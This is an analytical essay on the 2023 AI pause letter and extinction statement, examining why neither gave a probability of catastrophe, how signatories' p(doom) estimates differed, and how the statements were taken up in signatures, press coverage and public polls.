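# AI risk warnings without probabilities: what the 2023 pause letter and extinction statement show about the value of numbers

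## What did the two 2023 statements say, and in what sense did they leave the risk unquantified?

In the spring of 2023, two nonprofit organisations published short public warnings about artificial intelligence (AI). The first called for a halt to training the most powerful systems, and the second named human extinction as a risk. Both reflected an old worry that people might build machines more capable than themselves and fail to control them, or that someone might use such machines to cause destruction. Guesses about how likely this is, among those who study the question, range from practically zero to near certainty. Neither warning gave a probability, yet scientists and executives signed them and the press reported them widely. The two warnings are therefore a useful test of whether a warning about AI needs a probability to spread concern, or gains anything from having one.

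An unquantified warning presents a harm as possible or serious but attaches no probability to it. Both 2023 statements do this, though in different ways.

### The pause letter

The earlier statement is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March 2023 and referred to here as the pause letter. The institute, founded in 2014, works on technologies that could greatly help or harm humanity. Its staff wrote the letter after consulting AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several advocacy groups, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The other signatories first saw the text when the institute asked them to sign. By 29 March, Fortune (2023) was reporting more than 1,100 names, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

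The pause letter's demand is fairly precise. For at least six months, starting immediately, all AI laboratories should stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, the language model OpenAI had released earlier that month. If they did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the pause to draw up shared safety protocols.

The pause letter describes the danger much more loosely. Its opening sentence states that systems that rival people in intelligence "can pose profound risks to society and humanity", and a footnote cites a dozen works of research in support. "Can" is a verbal probability, a word used in place of a number, and it gives very little information about likelihood. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on such words, describes a test with batteries that lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours.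 People thought that a battery "will" last 1.5 hours and that it "can" last 3.5. If readers interpret "can" the same way when it describes risks, "can pose profound risks" directs them to the worst outcomes in the range without indicating how likely those outcomes are.

Four questions follow, each beginning "Should we". The first three concern machines that flood the public with propaganda, the automation of all jobs, and nonhuman minds that might come to outnumber and replace people. The last is "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" Because these are questions, the signatories took no position on the odds. The questions also concern different outcomes, so anyone who wanted to add a probability would first have had to choose which harm it applied to. Propaganda was already a problem in 2023, while the replacement of humanity was conjecture. The letter does not contain the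 word "extinction".

The letter sets a burden of proof instead of giving odds. Under it, developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive", and the protocols should make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard of criminal trials. This standard implies a maximum acceptable chance of harm, since a system with a one-in-three chance of causing disaster would plainly fail it. But the letter doesn't specify that maximum, and two signatories could have had figures a thousandfold apart in mind.

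### The extinction statement

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit in San Francisco, published the second text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, or extinction statement. Its single 22-word sentence reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Bengio signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading AI developers.

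The center said in a short preface that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. Roughly, people have common knowledge of a view when they hold it, know that others hold it, and know that the others know this too. A signed statement can create common knowledge without giving a probability.

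The extinction statement is a claim about priority. It presupposes that a risk of extinction exists but does not say how large the risk is. Because priority depends on the number of lives at stake as well as the likelihood, people with very different estimates can sign in good conscience. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, and a one-in-ten chance to 800 million.

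The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war looks more like a measurement, and retellings soon strengthened it. The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, a New York Times report, wrote "on a par with". The ABC News headline for Zahn (2023), *AI leaders warn the technology poses 'risk of extinction'*, used "like pandemics and nuclear war". A reader could easily take any of these to mean equal odds, but the statement's own word, "alongside", does not make that claim.

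The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war can't be converted into a probability either. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to human survival, put the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at about 1 in 30 from an engineered pandemic and about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, a more than thirtyfold difference. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) reproduces these figures. Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction but is broader. Three years after Covid-19 arrived, most readers presumably had ordinary pandemics in mind, which are far more likely than such a catastrophe and far less deadly.

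### Figures that do not measure the danger

Numbers do appear in and around both texts. Six months is the length of the proposed pause. GPT-4 marks a threshold of capability, but a vague one. When critics objected that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the Future of Life Institute suggested using the amount of computation that goes into training as a stand-in. A laboratory could measure that amount exactly without knowing how likely the resulting system was to do harm.

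The Center for AI Safety's press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, say 61% of Americans* (2023) reports that Reuters and Ipsos questioned 4,415 US adults online between 9 and 15 May. Sixty-one percent agreed that AI poses risks to humanity, 22% disagreed and 17% were unsure. The 61% is the figure most open to misreading, because it is a share of people and not a probability of disaster. Someone who thought disaster had a 1% chance and someone who thought it had a 90% chance could both have agreed.

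### What a full estimate has to specify

A probability estimate is a number or range that states how likely a defined outcome is, usually by a stated date. Talk about AI is often less precise. The popular measure is p(doom), a person's own estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that people mean different scenarios by "doom" and that there is no standard method for estimating the figure. In the essay *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King listed some of the things it can mean, including death caused by AI within five to ten years, and death shortly after superintelligence arrives, if it does. One person could give very different probabilities for each without contradiction.

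The outcome has to be specified before it can be given a probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the death of all humans, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen while everyone stayed alive and prosperous. These outcomes can overlap, but a probability for one doesn't apply to the others.

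A probability also needs a deadline, because without one it can cover anything from next year to the remote future. AI researchers surveyed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) answered one of three versions of a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. One version had a limit of 100 years, another had no time limit, and the third concerned only catastrophes that follow from a failure to control AI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave roughly 50% for extinction with no time horizon. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years if neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown intervenes.

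Williams's condition matters as much as the deadline. Warnings are meant to provoke a response, and a forecast that assumes nobody acts may be far higher than one that allows for a response. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject, makes the related complaint in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* that a useful probability of doom has to depend on what people do.

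Last, a reported probability should come with its source, because "experts say 5%" and "an audience said 50%" are both accurate reports. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the median answer from an audience at Harvard fell in the 40–60% band, while AI researchers had given a median of 5% to nearly the same question. The paper attributes much of the gap to who chose to attend, along with changes in the wording, the answer format and the two years or more between the surveys. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) adds a third source, reporting the answers of 241 language models to the researchers' question.

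Few published figures meet all these requirements, but one from the forecasting platform Metaculus comes close. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Metaculus users put the probability of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5% as of March 2026, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. The forecast specifies the outcome, the date and who made it, but not the assumptions about policy.

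A quantified extinction statement might have run as follows, with an invented figure:

> Half of us think there is at least a 5 per cent chance that AI will kill every human before 2100 if governments add no new rules. Reducing that chance should be a global priority.

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Invented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Several, from propaganda to loss of control | Human extinction | Death of every human being |
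| Date | None | None | Before 2100 |
| Conditions | None stated | None stated | No new rules |
| Likelihood | "can" | "risk" | 5 per cent or more |
| Whose estimate | Nobody's | Nobody's | The upper half of the signatories |

Because the extinction statement gives no probability, readers can't compare its figure with estimates for other dangers, argue that it is too high, or ask in ten years whether the signatories have changed their minds about it. A version with a number would allow all three, but every added clause might lead a potential signatory to refuse to sign.

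A graded phrase such as "unlikely" would have given a rough indication of the probability, but readers interpret such phrases very differently. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that "likely" may mean a chance of at least 50% to one person and at least 75% to another. Some organisations therefore fix the meanings in advance. "Very unlikely" stands for 5–20% in the US intelligence guidelines, which Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities*. *Probability expression for changeable and changeless uncertainties* explains that most verbal phrases also have a direction, so that "possible" draws attention to the outcome happening, whereas a percentage leaves the direction open. For example, "a 5% chance of extinction" can alarm one reader and reassure another.

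### Uptake, and three claims about it

Whether a warning without a number worked depends on which kind of uptake one counts. Uptake is what happens to a warning after publication, and five kinds need to be considered separately. Signatures are the number and identity of the people who put their names to the text. Coverage is the reporting and discussion it received. Public belief is what ordinary people think, as measured by polls. The Reuters poll ended two weeks before the extinction statement appeared, so it cannot show any effect of the statement. Official response is action by governments, legislatures and international bodies. It includes UNESCO's call for countries to adopt its AI ethics framework in the week of the pause letter, whether or not the letter contributed to it. It excludes a request that same week for the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, because the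 request came from an advocacy group. Specialist use is how experts use the text in their own work. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, lists the extinction statement as its first reference.

Three claims about numbers are easy to confuse. The first is that they are necessary, so no warning achieves uptake without a probability. The second is that they are sufficient, so any warning with a probability achieves uptake. The third and most modest is that they help, so a warning achieves more with a probability than without one.

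One successful unquantified warning is enough to refute the first claim, at least for the kind of uptake it achieved. If a letter collects thousands of signatures but does not lead any government to act, it is evidence only that a warning can attract signatures without numbers. Refuting the second claim would require a warning that contained numbers and that nobody noticed.

The extinction statement does not settle the third either. It shows that a warning can have an effect without a figure, but not how large the effect would have been with one. Similarly, when Reinhold Messner and Peter Habeler climbed Everest without bottled oxygen in 1978, they proved that it was not necessary, but not that it was no help, and most climbers still carry it. The statement had famous signatories, was a single short sentence, and came out six months after ChatGPT, and any of these might have made up for the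 lack of a figure.

The disagreement is over this third claim. *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that honestly answering how likely AI is to kill everyone is a useful way to tell newcomers that the arguments deserve attention. King, by contrast, thinks that explicit probabilities strike most people as odd, and that attaching them to a claim that already sounds odd gives listeners a reason to reject both. Deciding between these views requires comparing warnings that are as similar as possible except that only some include a probability.

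## Why was no probability included, and would one have cost signatures?

In their accounts to journalists, critics and a parliament, the drafters of both texts explained why they had kept the wording general, but none gave a reason for leaving out a probability, so the reason has to be inferred. They wanted signatures from people who disagreed with one another, and a number would have given those people one more thing to disagree about. It is harder to say how many signatures a number would have lost, but a survey of AI researchers and interviews with signatories allow a rough answer.

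### What the drafters said

In the fullest account of the extinction statement, Dan Hendrycks, the executive director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that it was kept brief to unite experts who shared a general concern about powerful AI but might disagree about the specific risks or how to prevent them. The center had not wanted to push "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would have diluted the message. Hendrycks was talking about remedies, but his reasoning extends easily enough to probabilities, since people can object to a figure as well as a policy.

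Brevity alone doesn't explain the omission. The preamble was more than twice as long as the statement, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* pointed out, so the center could have put a figure there without changing the statement. The center also used numbers elsewhere. Its press release included a 61% poll figure, which its *AI Safety Newsletter #9* repeated a week later. Hendrycks also had his own estimate. In 2023 he put his p(doom) above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier, according to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

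Hendrycks wanted to correct a misconception about how many people were worried about AI. He told Roose that many people, even within the field, wrongly thought there were only "a handful of doomers", and he described the statement as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal who says he initiated the statement, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that human extinction from AI had been a taboo subject for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. Krueger called the current level of risk unacceptable, but he did not tell the committee how high he thought it was or why the statement had no figure.

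If fear kept people from speaking, a long list of respected names would do more to remove it than a number would. The center first showed the statement to a few prominent experts, including Hinton, and it then reached the major AI laboratories, where some employees signed. Someone who hesitates to admit a taboo belief will probably look at who has already admitted it, so an early refusal by one famous expert could have led many others to refuse later.

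The Future of Life Institute was similarly relaxed about disagreement over the pause letter. When some signatories hedged their support in public, the institute replied that signatories did not all have to agree with the letter completely, and that full consensus on the difficult issues was impossible. It also reassured readers who thought talk of human-level AI was hype. Its answers to critics covered the length of the pause, competition with other countries and present-day harms, but not the probability of disaster.

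Max Tegmark, the institute's president, has used numbers much more readily when writing or speaking for himself. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, Tegmark (2023) cited the finding, from a 2022 survey, that half of AI researchers gave at least a 10% probability to human extinction from AI. Two years later, he and three of his students proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. It is named after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, News Sniffer's copy of a Guardian article, Compton said in a 1959 interview that he had approved the first atomic bomb test after calculating that the odds of a runaway fusion reaction were slightly less than one in three million.

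PC Gamer reported that Tegmark's own calculation of the Compton constant was 90%. He argued that a method shared by several companies would create political pressure for safety, so he evidently thinks probabilities can help win an argument. But companies would have to calculate and defend the Compton constant themselves, whereas thousands of strangers would have had to accept a number in the pause letter.

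The difference between the two lists of signatories gives Hendrycks's reasoning some support. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed the extinction statement, which, as Fortune (2023) remarked, hardly had more nuance. Several other leading figures who hadn't signed the letter also signed the statement. One obvious difference was that the statement didn't ask anyone to stop training anything. This is evidence about the effect of including a demand, not a probability, but it suggests that prominent people will reject a whole text because of one element.

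### How far apart the signatories were

Including a probability would have lost few signatures if the signatories had roughly agreed on one, but they did not. The table below lists estimates by people who signed the extinction statement, with the outcome each had in mind, as far as they specified it. Amodei's figure and the lower of Hinton's two come from Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published in September 2026, and the rest come from the If Anyone Builds It page.

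| Signatory | Year | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | p(doom), not defined further | Over 80% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 2023 | "AI doom" | 70% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | "The existential threat" | Over 50% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | Reported 2026 | p(doom) | 10–20% |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 2024 | AI wipes everyone out, no time limit | 50% |
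| Paul Christiano, US AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |
| Paul Christiano | 2023 | Most humans die within the same 10 years | 20% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | About 20% |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | She herself dies from AI before 2100 | About 20% |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Reported 2026 | A catastrophic outcome | 10–25% |
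| Jan Leike, Anthropic | 2023 | p(doom) | Between 10% and 90% |
| Shane Legg, Google DeepMind | 2011 | Human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |

Altman is missing because he gave no figure in either statement these reporters quoted. In 2023 he told a US Senate subcommittee that if the technology went wrong, it could "go quite wrong", and in 2026 he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters".

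Several of the estimates were made years away from May 2023, so they don't show exactly what each person believed on signing. Some are also very rough. One of Hinton's two figures is at least two and a half times the other, and he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Leike accepted a range that an interviewer had offered rather than producing his own.

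If the statement had included Hendrycks's figure of 80%, everyone else in the table would have had to refuse to sign, except Leike at the very top of his range. At 25%, Bengio and Krakovna would have refused, and Amodei would have been a borderline case. Christiano could have signed at 25% if the sentence described an irreversibly damaged future, but not if it described most people dying. At 10%, nearly everyone could have signed, with only Legg in doubt. But the people in the table had all given a number in public, and they may well be more worried than the hundreds of signatories who never did.

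### A simple model of signing

It helps to set out what a number does to a person's decision. Let *p* be the probability that someone gives to extinction from AI. Let *t* be that person's threshold, the lowest probability at which they would call the risk a global priority. Let *x* be the figure in the text. In the simplest case, people decide as follows:

- They sign the plain sentence if *p* is at least *t*.
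- They sign a version that puts the risk at "at least *x*" only if *p* is at least *t* and also at least *x*.

Including the number therefore loses the signatures of everyone whose *p* lies between *t* and *x*, and it can never gain any. A researcher who thinks extinction has a 4% chance, and that anything above 1% deserves priority, signs the plain sentence but refuses a version with 10%. A colleague at 30% with the same threshold signs both. A third researcher, also at 30%, would give priority only to dangers that are more likely than not, and signs neither. Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, believes the probability is effectively zero, as *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* notes. His estimate would fall below almost any threshold, and he had not signed when the statement came out.

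The loss is largest when thresholds are low, because many people with small probabilities then sign the plain sentence. There are some hints that worried people do have low thresholds. James Koppel, a software quality specialist who signed the pause letter, argued in an interview for *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind. Yudkowsky and Soares's page calls a 5% chance of killing everyone an obvious cause for extreme alarm. Both are thresholds for stopping AI, and a threshold for merely giving the problem priority would presumably be lower.

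Putting numbers into the model requires knowing how estimates are distributed across the field. The best source is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023, five months after the extinction statement. They emailed researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 responded, or 15% of those they reached.

Nearly all the respondents answered a general question, for which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the extremely bad outcome was 5%. About 58% of respondents gave it at least 5%, about 38% at least 10%, and one in ten at least 25%.

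The table applies the model to 100 such researchers, assuming that they all have the same threshold.

| Text | Would sign if everyone's threshold is 5% | Would sign if everyone's threshold is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 58 | 38 |
| "At least 5%" | 58 | 38 |
| "At least 10%" | 38 | 38 |
| "At least 25%" | 10 | 10 |

With a threshold of 5%, a figure of 10% loses about a third of the signatures, and a figure of 25% loses more than four-fifths. With Koppel's threshold of 1%, a 10% figure could lose anywhere from about a third to nearly two-thirds, because the published results don't show how many respondents fell between 1% and 5%. A cautious figure loses no signatures if everybody's threshold is at least as high, which is why "at least 5%" loses nobody in this table.

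Another survey question gives a rough check on how many people would have signed without a number. 70% of respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research more than it does now, compared with the 38% who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. This suggests that a 10% figure would lose almost half of the people who think the subject deserves more attention. The comparison is loose, because wanting more research is a milder position than ranking AI with nuclear war, and some respondents read a definition of safety research that included work on bias. Still, it fits the idea that people agree about priorities more readily than about odds. Even optimists can agree about priorities, since nearly half of the 68% who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

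### How much the wording of the outcome matters

The share of researchers whose estimates would reach 10% depends on which outcome the statement describes. Between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10% on the three versions of the extinction question, which followed the general one. The range usually given in summaries, 38% to 51%, also includes the result from the general question.

| Question: what is the probability of... | Respondents | Median | Mean |
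|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | about 2,700 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The 51% must come from the question about control, because it is the only one with a median as high as 10%. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet respondents who read about loss of control gave a median twice as high as those who read the broader question. Grace and colleagues assigned different respondents to the two questions at random, so the wording probably accounts for much of the gap. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

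The drafters of a numbered statement would have faced the same problem. They could have attracted more signatures for the same figure by describing the danger vividly, even if the description covered a narrower and therefore less likely event. Grace and colleagues mention a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when participants first saw the odds of other improbable events. For many people, *p* is probably closer to an answer they make up when asked than to the fixed belief assumed in the model.

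The people the organisers approached were also more likely to be worried already than the average researcher in the survey. The self-selected Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gave a median answer of around 50%, so a 10% figure would probably have deterred few of them from signing.

On the other hand, the center also recruited signatories from outside AI research, and boasted in its newsletter that they included philosophers, legal scholars, climate scientists and pandemic experts. A climate scientist can reasonably agree that a danger deserves priority because Hinton and Bengio think so, but would find it harder to justify endorsing a figure of 10% on someone else's authority.

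Some people also object to any figure, so the model underestimates how many signatures a number would lose. Yudkowsky and Soares warn on their page that a high probability of doom could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A person may give a high number because they think humanity could prevent disaster but won't, and listeners may take it to mean that nothing can be done. They also compare the exchange of p(doom) figures in Silicon Valley to trading baseball cards. Someone with these objections might believe that extinction is very likely and still refuse to sign a sentence with "at least 10%" in it.

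### What signatories of the pause letter told interviewers

The model's biggest assumption is that people sign only what they believe. Struckman and Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collected evidence on this in the weeks after the pause letter came out. They sent 143 emails to the first hundred signatories whose addresses were public and to nearly every early signatory connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke directly to 21 people, including retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives.

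Many who signed the pause letter didn't agree with its text. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, also a computer scientist, thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons. One anonymous signatory had not read all of it. Almost nobody had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenarios that parts of the letter warned about.

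The signatories wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Some hoped to give companies an excuse to be cautious in a race that none of them could safely quit on its own. Baeza-Yates saw that the letter could have an impact because such prominent people had signed it. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, expressed the general attitude when he said that you weigh up a document like this and "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

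Rosman decided quite differently from the rule in the model. If people judge a text as a whole, a figure they think is too high counts against signing, but the rest of the text can outweigh it. Suppose researchers will accept a number up to twice their own. Everyone at 5% or above would then sign a version with "at least 10%", so it would get 58 signatures out of 100 instead of 38. With a threshold of 5%, the plain sentence also gets 58, so including the number would lose no signatures. The factor of two is invented, but Vardi seems to have tolerated a much larger gap.

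The interviews are a weak test of how often disagreement stops people from signing, because Struckman and Kupiec wrote only to people who had signed. Anyone who declined because of a sentence they couldn't accept is missing from the sample. The 37 contributors show that disagreement does not always prevent a signature, but not how often it does. Struckman and Kupiec called the sample exceptionally small and biased. Three-quarters of the people they emailed did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually keen to explain their reservations.

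Signatories can also overlook a bad line more easily in a letter of several paragraphs than in a single sentence. Vardi could dislike most of the pause letter and still value it as a public statement by technology leaders that AI was too important to leave to the free market. In a 22-word statement, a percentage would have been one of the main claims, and a journalist could have asked every signatory whether they believed it. Adding a number to the pause letter would probably have lost fewer signatures than the model predicts, though the model's estimate may be more accurate for the extinction statement.

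### The signature that Bruce Schneier regretted

Leaving the number out also had a drawback, because people could sign without holding the belief that readers attributed to them. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed the extinction statement and then read headlines saying that experts had warned of human extinction. On 1 June 2023, two days after the statement's release, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI posed a risk of extinction. He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but not panicking over, and he had understood the statement to mean that.

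Schneier had read the sentence as a comparison. He thought pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI belonged in the same category, and that asking for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" and concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

Under the model, Schneier should have refused to sign, because his *p* was close to zero. He signed because he applied his threshold to a different outcome, a catastrophe that most of humanity would survive. The wording "at least a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction" would have been much harder to read that way, and he would almost certainly have declined. The center would have lost one signature, but from someone who did not hold the view it was trying to make common knowledge.

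In the model, the least worried people would have been the first to withhold their signatures if the statement had included a number. Some of them may have been people like Schneier, whose names made the consensus look broader than it was. Others would have been researchers who put the risk at 3% or 4% and sincerely think that extinction from AI deserves priority, and losing them would have understated the consensus. Nobody knows the proportions, because the center didn't ask signatories for estimates. Schneier is also a single case, and since he missed a word in the statement, he might have missed a number too.

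He also agreed with three critics, Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was still some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee. The statement gives no timeframe for extinction, so someone who feared it within ten years and someone who feared it within two hundred could both sign.

The center could have avoided much of this by asking signatories for their own estimates and publishing the range beneath the sentence. Nobody would have had to accept anyone else's number, so the loss in the model would not have arisen. Employees who already feared for their careers would still have had to reveal more than a signature does, and people who regard every such figure as a wild guess might have left the space blank. But Schneier would probably have noticed the word "extinction" if he had been asked for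 its probability, because he would have had to write down something close to zero.

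## How widely were the statements taken up, and by whom?

Many signatories had reservations, but most readers saw only the texts and the famous names beneath them. Over the following months, journalists, pollsters and heads of government used one text or the other. But no AI company paused, and Americans' worry about AI hardly increased.

### Signatures

Fortune reported more than 1,100 names on the pause letter. Two days later, the signatories included over 1,800 chief executives and over 1,500 professors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). Later totals conflict. Struckman and Kupiec wrote that the letter had gained over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. A year after publication, Aguirre (2024), a co-founder of the institute that collected the signatures, put the total at more than 30,000 in *The Pause Letter*.

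| Date of count | Signatures on the pause letter | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | Over 1,100 | Fortune |
| Spring 2023 | Over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| March 2024 | More than 30,000 | Aguirre |
| August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

The two larger figures probably measure different things, since signatures do not normally disappear by the thousand. Struckman and Kupiec gave no source for theirs. Most likely, 50,000 people or more filled in the form and the Future of Life Institute later published only the names that passed its checks. It had good reason to check, because someone shared the letter on social media before the planned launch and pranksters then added the names of people who had never signed. By 31 March the institute had tightened its procedure, but it vouched only for the names at the top of the list.

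The lower figure is safer to use. By that count, the letter gained fewer than 2,000 names between March 2024 and August 2026, which shows how quickly interest in signing faded.

The extinction statement had far fewer signatories. CIO Dive counted more than 300 at launch, and *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (Hayward, 2023), published in the New Statesman the next day, gave more than 350. Neither the Center for AI Safety's press release nor the list of names on its website gives a total. The center confirmed each signatory by email or through personal contact. Someone helping the organisers explained online that they published only names above a certain level of prominence, because they thought a selective list would have more authority.

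Anyone could sign the pause letter, while the Center for AI Safety turned most people away from the extinction statement, so the letter's lead of roughly a hundred to one is weak evidence of which text people preferred. Who signed is a better comparison. Besides the laboratory heads, the center lists Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the former UN disarmament chief Angela Kane and several professors at Chinese universities. The absences were mostly corporate. At launch, no leaders from Meta had signed, nor had anyone from Amazon or Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

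### Coverage and searches

The extinction statement reached the front page of the New York Times. *AISN #28* (2023), the Center for AI Safety's review of the year, also lists coverage by the BBC, Reuters, the Guardian, the Financial Times, the Wall Street Journal and five other outlets. Although the center was listing its own successes and didn't report how many articles appeared or how long the interest lasted, few warnings of any kind get into all of those outlets.

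Struckman and Kupiec called the public reaction to the pause letter "explosive". Commentators argued over whether a pause was possible, whether the letter concerned the right dangers, and what sort of organisation had written it. They also paid close attention to who had signed, although only a few signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark, became known for their views. Struckman and Kupiec thought the experts' signatures gave the letter the credibility that made it famous. They offered no measurement to support this, but it fits what signatories told them about the value of prominent names.

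Both texts also came out at a good time to get news coverage. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news articles from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 by counting semantic frames, the types of situation that the words in a sentence call to mind. AI coverage increased enormously, including at outlets that had paid little attention to the subject before. A larger share of AI mentions also came in sentences with quotations and comments. A signed warning would have been convenient for journalists who wanted expert opinion on AI. But the study acknowledges that such counts can't establish causation, so they don't separate the effect of the two texts from the general excitement about AI.

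Heavy coverage didn't lead many people to look the subject up. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the pause letter, the extinction statement and the first international AI safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until they jumped in late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides that followed conversations with chatbots. Search data are an imperfect measure of interest, because someone who has read a newspaper article about a 22-word statement may have nothing left to look up. Still, the jump shows that AI news can prompt searches, which the two warnings apparently did not do.

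Trippenbach and colleagues think the subject of extinction is itself the obstacle. They tested messages on 1,063 people, and existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They gave three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unconnected to their own lives. A probability would not obviously help with any of these. The researchers had a position to defend, since they were arguing for campaigns about everyday harms. A message that moves people less in a test may also still matter if it reaches a prime minister.

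### Agreement among the public

On 2 and 3 June 2023, within days of the extinction statement's release, the research organisation Rethink Priorities showed it to US adults and estimated that 59% of the adult population agreed with it and 26% disagreed. When it asked about support instead of agreement, 58% supported the statement and 22% opposed it. Adults aged 18 to 24 were the most likely to disagree, but a majority agreed in every age group.

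The estimates come from 2,407 people who had volunteered for paid online surveys. Rethink Priorities adjusted for this by working out how opinions varied with age, education, party and other characteristics, then applying the results to the makeup of the population. Pollsters often use this method successfully, but it can't correct for every difference between people who join survey panels and people who don't.

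People also agree with a statement much more readily than they worry about what it describes. In the same poll, 68% said that they worried at most "a little bit" in daily life about the negative effects of AI. The figure was 71% in a similar poll of 2,444 adults that Rethink Priorities conducted on 14 April, after the pause letter but before the extinction statement. The share who worried "a fair amount" rose from 21% to 24%. A random American from the June poll would have been more worried than one from the April poll about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Rethink Priorities could not rule out that the level of worry had stayed the same.

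The two polls also can't show that the statement caused even this small change. That would require a control group of similar people who had not come across the statement or the reporting on it. Plenty of other AI news came out between the polls, including Altman's appearance before the Senate subcommittee. The statement might have raised worry slightly, prevented a fall, or had no effect. The 59% doesn't measure how far the statement had spread either, because respondents read it in the questionnaire and could agree without having heard of it before.

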